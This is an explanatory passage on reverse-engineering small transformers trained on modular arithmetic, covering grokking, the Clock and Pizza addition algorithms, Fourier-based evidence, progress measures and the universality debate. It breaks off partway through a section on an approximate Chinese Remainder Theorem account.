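# Reverse-engineering small transformers trained on modular arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks

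## The task, the network and delayed generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Reverse-engineering a network means recovering that procedure from the weights by working out what each part computes and how the parts together produce the answer. This field of research is called mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which treats a network as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs.

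Large language models are poor first subjects for reverse-engineering because they have billions of weights and their tasks rarely have an exact description. Some researchers therefore train very small networks on exact mathematical tasks. They then know every correct answer in advance and can test every possible input, and one person can inspect all the weights. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, attribute the success of such projects largely to this kind of ground truth. However, researchers can know the correct answers without knowing how a network computes them, since there is more than one way to add two numbers. Stander and colleagues disagree with an earlier team about how the same kind of network works.

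The most studied task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network on this task with inputs of the form "a b =", where a and b run from 0 to 112. That gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

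### From two numbers to 113 scores

The network is a transformer, the type used in current language models, with only one layer. It receives three symbols: a, b and the equals sign. Each number enters as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1 that marks which number it is. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4 or that 100 is large, so the network has to learn any arithmetic structure during training.

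In the first step, the embedding, the network uses a table of weights to assign each symbol a vector, here a list of 128 values. It then adds a second vector that depends on whether the symbol comes first, second or third. Up to this point, the network has processed each symbol independently of the other two.

Attention combines information about a and b at the equals sign. The layer has four attention heads working in parallel, and each scores how relevant every symbol is to the equals sign. The softmax function turns these scores into positive proportions that sum to 1. In the trained network, the equals sign gives almost no weight to itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so the proportion for a is very nearly e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)), where s(a) and s(b) are the two scores, and b gets the rest. The head then mixes transformed copies of a's and b's vectors in these proportions and adds the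 result to the vector at the equals sign. Because the proportions depend on a and b, the mixture contains products of quantities computed from the two numbers, which adding vectors alone could not produce.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer comes next and has 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 values at the equals sign, adds a constant, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU is the only non-linear step in the layer. Another table of weights converts the 512 activations back into 128 values, which the network adds to the vector already at the equals sign.

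The unembedding, a final table of weights, turns the 128 values into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. It has a little over 220,000 weights, which is few by current standards but far more than the number of training examples, and ample for memorising them.

Researchers look for circuits within such a network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Zoom In*, in work on image-recognition networks, and defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. Features are directions in the space of neuron activations that stand for some property of the input. More loosely, a circuit is a part of a network, with its weights, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah and colleagues stressed that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who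 understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation. They remove one component, or replace its output with something uninformative, and measure the network again. Nanda and colleagues did this with whole parts of their transformer, using the loss, a measure of error that falls towards zero as the network puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Setting the attention heads' output to zero raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also cut the direct path by which the vector from the attention layer bypasses the MLP. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss remained below one millionth, whether they replaced the path's output with zero or with its average value. The logits are therefore,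 to a good approximation, weighted sums of the 512 neuron activations, which greatly simplifies the analysis. Such an ablation shows that a component matters but doesn't show what it computes.

### Grokking

Interest in these tasks began when Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small two-layer transformers to fill in tables of operations, such as addition, division or the composition of permutations, after seeing only some of the entries. Each element was an abstract symbol, so the task resembled a Sudoku. In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, and half of the table was used for training. The network answered the training questions almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, its accuracy barely rose above chance before step 100,000 and became near-perfect only at around a million steps.

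Power and colleagues used the term grokking for generalisation to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted the training examples perfectly. It contradicted the usual expectation that once performance on new data stops improving, any further gains will be small. A simple lack of capacity could not explain the delay, because when the researchers assigned wrong answers to up to 1,000 of the training examples, the networks memorised those too, and generalisation on the correct examples hardly suffered.

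The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table available, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern for addition modulo 97, and uses a training share of only 20%, or 1,882 of 9,409 pairs, because larger shares made the delay disappear. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power and colleagues memorised up to 95% of the entries but did not generalise within the allotted training time.

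Weight decay plays a large part in delayed generalisation. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so weights stay large only if they continue to reduce the loss. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, it removes a thousandth of each weight per step. Power and colleagues compared several changes to training on the permutation task and found weight decay the most effective, more than halving the amount of data needed compared with most of the others. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values also helped, though less. They inferred that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

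The evidence on whether grokking requires weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a training technique that discourages overfitting. Yet the well-known run on division used no weight decay, which Power and colleagues left out to show how late generalisation can begin. The two set-ups differ in depth, training time and the number of examples per training step, so the results need not conflict. It is safer to conclude that weight decay greatly speeds up grokking, and that some small networks do not grok without it or a substitute.

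Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. They used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no neurons. There are still several competing explanations, and researchers usually test them on modular addition. For example, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) starts by reproducing grokking for addition modulo 97, training on half of the pairs. Grokked networks are useful for reverse-engineering because they give correct answers to questions that were not in their training data, so their weights must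 contain something other than a list of memorised answers.

### Looking for waves

Finding that something takes the right mathematical tool, since a table of 113 × 128 embedding weights looks like noise to the eye. For modular addition the tool is the discrete Fourier transform. It rests on the fact that any function f of the numbers 0 to p−1, however irregular, is a sum of waves. For an odd p,

f(x) = c + Σ [aₖ cos(2πkx/p) + bₖ sin(2πkx/p)], with k running from 1 to (p−1)/2.

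The frequency k is the whole number of cycles the wave completes as x goes from 0 to p−1 and back round to 0. With p = 113, there are 56 frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine coefficient. Together with the constant c, that gives 113 coefficients for 113 function values, so the transform neither loses nor adds information. Higher frequencies add nothing new because, when x is a whole number, the cosines for k and p−k are equal and the sines differ only in sign.

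The transform is useful because of the pattern of its coefficients. A function that equals 1 at x = 0 and 0 everywhere else, like a single memorised entry in a table, has the same cosine coefficient, 2/p, at all 56 frequencies. By contrast, a function built from a few regular waves has a few large coefficients and the others close to zero. Mathematicians call such a transform sparse.

Each of the 128 values in the embedding is a function of the input number, so a Fourier transform can show which frequencies carry weight. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible weight. Values without periodic structure would have had weight spread across all 56. They concluded that the network adds by rotation on a circle. The sparse transform alone does not establish this, because it identifies the waves in the embedding but not what the later layers do with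 them.

### Groups, and whether networks converge

Modular addition belongs to a much larger family of tasks. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation must be associative, some element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The integers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 4, because 2 + 4 = 6, which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 6.

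A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. The textbook section *Cosets* uses the example of {0, 3}, which is a subgroup of the numbers modulo 6 because 3 + 3 = 0 and every other sum of its members also stays in the set. Adding a fixed number to each member of a subgroup gives a coset. Here, adding 1 gives {1, 4} and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. Together with {0, 3}, these cosets divide the whole group into sets of equal size. Any member of {1, 4} plus any member of {2, 5} is in {0, 3}, so one can work out the coset of the answer from the cosets of the inputs alone. This shortcut isn't available for a prime modulus such as 113. As *Cosets and Factor Groups* explains, the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, so the only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group.

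Because the networks receive abstract symbols, only the group structure of a task can affect how they learn it. For example, multiplication modulo 7 without zero is the same task for a network as addition modulo 6 with the symbols renamed. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7, so every non-zero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 6. Power and colleagues pointed out that the same reasoning applies to any prime modulus. Their measurements agree with this, since networks needed about the same amount of data for division as for subtraction.

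The second standard example is S5, the group of all permutations of five objects. It has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements, and its operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. The order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two places and then the second and third gives BCADE, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. S5 also has many subgroups, so it can be divided into cosets in many ways. In 2022, Power and colleagues saw traces of this structure when they plotted the output weights of their trained networks in two dimensions. Some plots for modular addition were circular, and for S5 the permutations formed clusters, each of which was a coset. They presented these plots as qualitative observations and did not explain how the networks computed their answers.

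Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this family of tasks to examine the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that several image networks of different designs had detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture.

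If the hypothesis holds, what researchers learn from one small network carries over to others, perhaps including the large models in everyday use. Olah and colleagues imagine that researchers could then compile a catalogue of features comparable to the periodic table. If it fails, each network needs its own investigation, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that the field should then focus on automated methods that work directly on the models people care about. The hypothesis could also be partly true, and later work distinguishes a weak form of it from a strong one.

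Olah and colleagues themselves raised a difficulty with testing whether different image networks learn the same features. Two features in different networks can be correlated but represent different things, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector might. Group operations ease this problem because mathematicians have already worked out the structures that a group contains. Researchers can therefore compare each network with that known list as well as with other networks.

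## How a one-layer transformer adds on a circle, and how the circuit forms

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the later layers of their modulus-113 network turn the waves in the embedding into an answer. They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication, and later researchers call it the Clock algorithm. Moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two, because a full turn returns the hand to where it started. The network adds the same way, but on several circles at once.

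Let w_k = 2πk/P, with P = 113. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, so its coordinates on the circle are cos(w_k·a) and sin(w_k·a). Adding 113 to a moves the point k full turns, back to where it started. Adding angles therefore adds the numbers modulo 113.

The embedding supplies the coordinates of a and b at a few frequencies. The attention and MLP layers multiply them together to get the coordinates of the sum. With A for the angle w_k·a and B for the angle w_k·b, the school formulas for adding angles are:

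cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Since A + B is the angle w_k(a+b), the output weights can then compare the sum with every possible answer c:

cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c)

Each logit belongs to one fixed c, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the network can store as weights. The comparison then needs only a weighted sum. This sum is exactly 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer. The network then adds up the results over its key frequencies, the few that it uses to compute answers. The logit for c is approximately Σ αₖ cos(w_k(a+b−c)), where αₖ is the strength of frequency k.

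Take 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves remainder 13. At frequency 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring full turns, 55 lies at 92/113 of a turn and 71 at 90/113. Together they make 182/113, which is 69/113 after a full turn, and this is where 13 lies. But 21 lies at 68/113, right beside it, and scores 0.998 against 1. A single frequency does pick out the right answer, only by a tiny margin. Adding several frequencies widens the margin because all the waves peak at the right answer, while their other near-peaks fall in different places. With equal strengths, the five key frequencies of this network give the following scores:

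| Frequency | Answer 13 (right) | Answer 21 | Answer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, 21 nearly ties with 13, but frequency 35 cancels this by putting 21 almost half a turn away from 13. Over all five frequencies, the closest rivals are 29 and 110, which each total about 2.6. In the trained network, the strongest frequency counts about 1.6 times as much as the weakest.

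### The evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence. The first is that the periodic structure continues beyond the embedding. The embedding has weight on six frequencies, and the later layers make significant use of five of them. The attention proportions and neuron activations also rise and fall periodically with a and b. Each logit can be written, with a two-dimensional Fourier transform, as a sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Only 20 of these products are of significant size, and they are the four products in the addition formulas above for each of the five key frequencies.

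Next they examined the table of weights that leads from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. Its rank, the number of independent directions in the neuron activations that affect the logits, could be as high as 113 but is about 10, with a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. The part of the table not captured by these ten directions is less than 0.55% of its overall size. If the network runs the Clock algorithm, the neuron activations along these directions should vary as cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). Those functions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance across inputs. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits as a whole.

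Some attention heads and the MLP neurons compute the products. Two of the four heads each multiply waves at a single frequency, 35 for one and 52 for the other, because their attention proportions and the vectors they mix both vary at that frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the waves from the embedding, so the MLP neurons compute the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of waves at just one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Those that share a frequency contribute to the cosine and sine of that frequency in the output.

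Ablations test whether the network depends on this structure. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007. When they erased the ten output directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than uniform guessing (4.7).

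This is strong evidence that the circuit produces the network's answers, but it isn't quite a complete description of the network. A complete description would reproduce the loss rather than improve it, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency formula well. The fits also describe what the neurons output without deriving it from ReLU, so other accounts of the middle step, such as the Pizza algorithm, remain possible.

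Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same result, with three or four key frequencies each. One network used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. If these networks run the same algorithm, they run it with different frequencies.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues then applied their explanation to earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and have a causal link to it.

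Restricted loss estimates how well the circuit would do alone. It is the loss after taking the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits and setting every term to zero except the constant and the 20 terms that make up cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised entries spread over all 56 frequencies, so removing five should barely affect the loss of a network that relies on memory, but should greatly increase the loss of one that relies on the circuit.

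Memorisation lasts until about epoch 1,400. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, which in this set-up is a single training step. Training loss and excluded loss fall together while test loss and restricted loss remain high, so the network is fitting its training examples without using the key frequencies.

During circuit formation, which lasts until epoch 9,400, the ordinary loss curves are nearly flat, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrinks. The network is gradually relying less on memorization and more on the circuit to answer the training examples. Cleanup follows and lasts until about epoch 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, the sum of the squared weights drops sharply, and test loss suddenly falls.

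Test accuracy jumps so late because the memorising weights and the circuit both contribute to the logits. On training questions, both push the logits towards the right answer. The circuit also does this on unseen questions, but there the memorising weights add what amounts to noise, which can outweigh the circuit's margin. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so it can stay low while the margin grows and then rise quickly once the noise shrinks. Accuracy with only the key frequencies improved before ordinary test accuracy did, which supports this explanation.

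Weight decay drives both changes. Once the training loss is near zero, it favours whichever mechanism gives the same answers with smaller weights. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form at all. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, worked as a substitute at two of three settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never worked. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Clock algorithm requires, whereas the absolute penalty discourages this.

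### Forecasting the jump

Restricted and excluded loss are more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. Calculating either requires the key frequencies, which differ between runs and which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. They mention a variant of excluded loss that takes the maximum over all 56 frequencies, but using it still requires knowing that the network will solve the task with waves. They also acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when the jump will happen.

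More recent measures don't need the finished circuit. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracks how evenly the variance of the network's last internal vectors spreads over their d dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th principal direction, the measure is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d. It equals 1 when all directions share the variance equally and 0 when one direction holds it all, so a circuit that uses only a few directions should lower it. In one-layer transformers trained on three modular tasks, it fell below about 0.61 before generalisation in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps earlier. A formula fitted to the decline predicted when the network would generalise 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% range of about 6,000 steps either way.

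Truong and colleagues also found causal evidence, since artificially keeping the measure high delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. But the threshold differs between tasks, and a low value doesn't guarantee generalisation, because in networks without attention the measure collapsed without grokking afterwards. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) cites earlier experiments on six operations modulo 97 that found a different signal. The loss began to curve much more steeply in directions away from the training path, 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised.

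### Why the circuit forms

Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is slower to learn than the memorising circuit it competes with, but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits with the same overall size of weights. Memorising becomes less efficient with every additional training example, while the efficiency of a general rule doesn't depend on how many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

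The theory led to four new predictions, which Varma and colleagues confirmed. A network can fall from perfect to low test accuracy if training continues with too little data for the general circuit to remain the more efficient one, which they called ungrokking. They also produced semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only partial accuracy. Some of Nanda and colleagues' earlier results fit this account. With modulus 53, where 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, their networks never generalised at the usual weight decay but did at five times that strength. With modulus 401 and some 48,000 examples, they generalised immediately.

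Efficiency explains why training settles on this circuit, but not how the circuit arises from random weights or why it uses certain frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses these questions in a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, no attention and modulus 23. The analysis replaces ReLU with squaring, which makes it easy to see where the products come from. Suppose a neuron responds to x and y with cos(wx+φ) + cos(wy+φ), where the phase φ shifts the wave. Squaring this gives, among other terms, cos(w(x+y)+2φ). If the neuron's output weight for answer j is cos(wj+2φ), multiplying the two gives a term in cos(w(x+y−j)), the same quantity as in the Clock algorithm. The trained ReLU networks have this pattern, with the output phase at twice the input phase.

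At the start of training, each neuron's weights contain all 11 possible frequencies at random strengths. He et al. prove that, from small starting weights, the frequencies within a neuron grow separately and at different rates. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and if its output phase starts close to double its input phase. Small initial advantages compound, so one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

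A single neuron adds poorly because squaring also produces unwanted terms that depend on φ. These terms cancel when many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle. The answers 2x and 2y still get a false boost, but in the idealised network it is half as large as the boost for x+y, so the correct answer still scores highest.

He and colleagues also find three stages of grokking, but theirs differ slightly. Their memorising network already contains a distorted version of the wave solution, with several frequencies growing in each neuron. Test loss then drops sharply as weight decay prunes the losing frequencies. The weights are still growing overall at this point, whereas in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues they were shrinking. Both networks show a gradual build-up followed by pruning, but the boundaries between phases may depend on the particular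 set-up.

### Addition in language models

A bigger objection is that one tiny network on one task shows little about large ones. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task. Nanda went further in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the forum post that first presented the work. Nanda wrote that people often overrate the work because its techniques are specific to modular addition, grokking needs finely balanced training conditions, and even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret. Large models may also have no single circuit to find. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue from a range of interpretability findings that outputs come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms,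 several of which may suffice for a task without any being indispensable. Ablation is then harder to interpret, because removing a mechanism that normally contributes may leave the output unchanged.

Nanda hoped that the algorithm would prove relevant to addition in language models, and the evidence on this question has grown. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reviews studies which found that language models represent numbers with periodic waves, or on a helix, which combines circles with a value that rises steadily with the number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with the Clock. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Because the model represents the months on a circle, one might expect it to rotate around that circle with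 period 12.

To find the month six months after August, Llama first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying a small part of the model's internal state from one question to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Counting answers like 114 as matches, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. At this stage it also represented 3 and 15 differently, though both stand for March. The circle of months was not detectable at the place where the model adds, and appeared there only several layers later. A circular representation is therefore weak evidence that a model adds by rotation, unless interventions show that the model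 computes with it.

The addition step does resemble the Clock. It takes place largely in the MLP at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer's total. Each neuron works mainly at one period, the number of steps after which its wave repeats: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period together produce a vector whose angle encodes the sum. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. Short periods sharpen the result, much as extra frequencies do in the small network. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd from even, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

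The two mechanisms use waves with different periods. In the small network, every wave fits a whole number of times into the modulus 113, so the rotation gives the remainder automatically. Llama's periods all divide 100 and suit decimal numbers, so it uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, and needs a second step to convert the sum into a month, weekday or hour. That step often fails. For questions about months that the model got wrong, the copying experiment recovered the correct intermediate sum in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion operates. They also had to amplify the waves tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute.

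The similarity is thus more in the components (waves and single-frequency neurons) than in the whole algorithm, and the evidence for it comes from one model. Behavioural evidence from other models is mixed. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. This is consistent with the model tracking parity separately from the exact digit, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B did not show this pattern on the same problems.

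## Clock and Pizza: when two networks run the same algorithm

The Clock algorithm multiplies waves in a by waves in b, partly in the attention layer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a network learns when attention cannot multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model A has constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight, while Model B has ordinary attention. Both networks solve the task and place the numbers on circles in their embeddings. According to Zhong and colleagues, Model B runs the Clock and Model A runs a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. One sentence of their paper swaps the two labels, but the measurements and the rest of the text are consistent with Model A running the Pizza.

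### Adding by averaging

The Pizza algorithm adds two numbers on a 12-hour dial by finding the point halfway between them and doubling its angle. For 2 + 4, the midpoint lies inside the circle in the direction of 3 o'clock, at 90°. Doubling gives 180°, which is 6 o'clock. For 8 + 10, the midpoint lies towards 9 o'clock, at 270°. Doubling gives 540°, which is 180° after a full turn, so the answer is again 6, the remainder when 18 is divided by 12. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name.

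With w_k = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint of a and b at frequency k is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

The factor in front depends only on how far apart a and b are, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When it is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side. The network therefore has to double the angle and ignore the sign, and absolute values achieve both, because for any angle t

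|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. Taking t = w_k(a+b)/2, the network subtracts the absolute value of the midpoint's second coordinate from that of its first and gets roughly |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b)). The same operation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output weights then compare the result with each possible answer c, as in the Clock:

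logit for c ≈ |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

None of this requires multiplying a's coordinates by b's. ReLUs can compute the absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Real networks use more terms than this minimal version. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced the weights for one circle and found 44 neurons whose combined output closely follows a cosine of the doubled angle.

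The Pizza algorithm's weakness is the extra factor |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, which is zero when two numbers lie opposite each other. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs that come closest, and small errors elsewhere can outweigh the signal.

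Using several circles makes up for this, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embedding to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain values of a−b. Its three main circles together reached 99.7%. The embedding also contains three circles at twice the main frequencies, which can handle pairs that are opposite on the main circles. On a dial that runs at double speed, 1 and 7 both land on 2 o'clock, and the point opposite is 8, the right answer. Likewise, 2 and 8 both land on 4 o'clock, opposite 10. But these extra circles contribute little to the finished network. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early in training and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

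### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for classifying networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. For each of 100 random combinations of a, b and c, they computed the gradient of the logit for c with respect to each vector and took the cosine similarity of the two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). They then averaged the 100 results. The Pizza averages the two vectors, so changing either has the same effect on the logit. In the Clock, the effect of changing a's coordinates depends on b's coordinates, so the gradients generally differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

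Distance irrelevance is calculated from the logits of correct answers only. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference a−b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza network the correct logit depends mainly on a−b, so pairs with the same difference have similar logits and the ratio is low. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. An exact Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving the ratio undefined, so Model B's high score reflects its imperfections. When one circle was isolated, Model B's correct logits varied with a+b. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this and attributed it to an inexact final comparison.

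They also compared both formulas with Model A's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas share the factor cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the 75% is not evidence that the model partly runs the Clock algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial Pizza logits and found that Clock-type waves explained 81% of their variance. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence for that algorithm unless it is compared with the fit to the other.

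Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between Model A and Model B by blending constant and ordinary attention. They called the proportion of ordinary attention the attention rate, which runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). Among networks with circular embeddings and a width of 128 values per vector, those with low rates learned the Pizza and those with high rates learned the Clock, with a clear boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary moved to higher rates. Their explanation is that wider linear layers are more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. At width 1,024 they found, after several tries, a network with fully ordinary attention that counted as a Pizza on both measures (0.995 and 0.156).

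But this picture covers only a minority of Zhong and colleagues' networks. They called an embedding circular if its four largest principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) each closely followed a single wave, scoring at least 99.5% on average. 34.31% of the one-layer transformers passed, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or looping curves, and the researchers did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

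### The argument against universality

Zhong and colleagues concluded that even simple tasks admit a surprising diversity of solutions. Other researchers took their results as a counterexample to universality. The argument goes like this:

1. If universality holds, similar networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm.
2. Models A and B are similar networks, trained on the same task, and both solve it.
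3. Model B multiplies the coordinates of its inputs, whereas Model A averages them and takes absolute values.
4. Networks that use such different operations run different algorithms.
5. So universality fails, even for addition.

One could reply that the models aren't similar enough, since constant attention removes a way to multiply. The wide Pizza network with ordinary attention weakens this reply, although it differs from Model B in width. A defender of universality is left to argue either that networks can use different operations and still run the same algorithm, or that these networks use the same operations after all. One group of researchers has argued both.

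### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, take the first option. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation into smaller ones. Because 91 = 7 × 13, a number modulo 91 is fixed by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. If a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 modulo 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 modulo 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. These lists are cosets, and the answer is 10, the only number in both.

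A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea. Suppose a neuron responds to a wave of frequency f, and f shares no factor with the modulus n. Let d be the number for which f·d leaves remainder 1 modulo n. Numbers that differ by d are then neighbours on that frequency's circle. An approximate coset around c is the set

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where k₁ and k₂ say how many steps it extends in each direction. With n = 59 and f = 15, d is 4, because 15 × 4 = 60. A neuron that responds most strongly to 10 also responds to 6 and 14, then somewhat less to 2 and 18. When f does share a factor with n, several numbers fall on the same point of the circle and form an exact coset.

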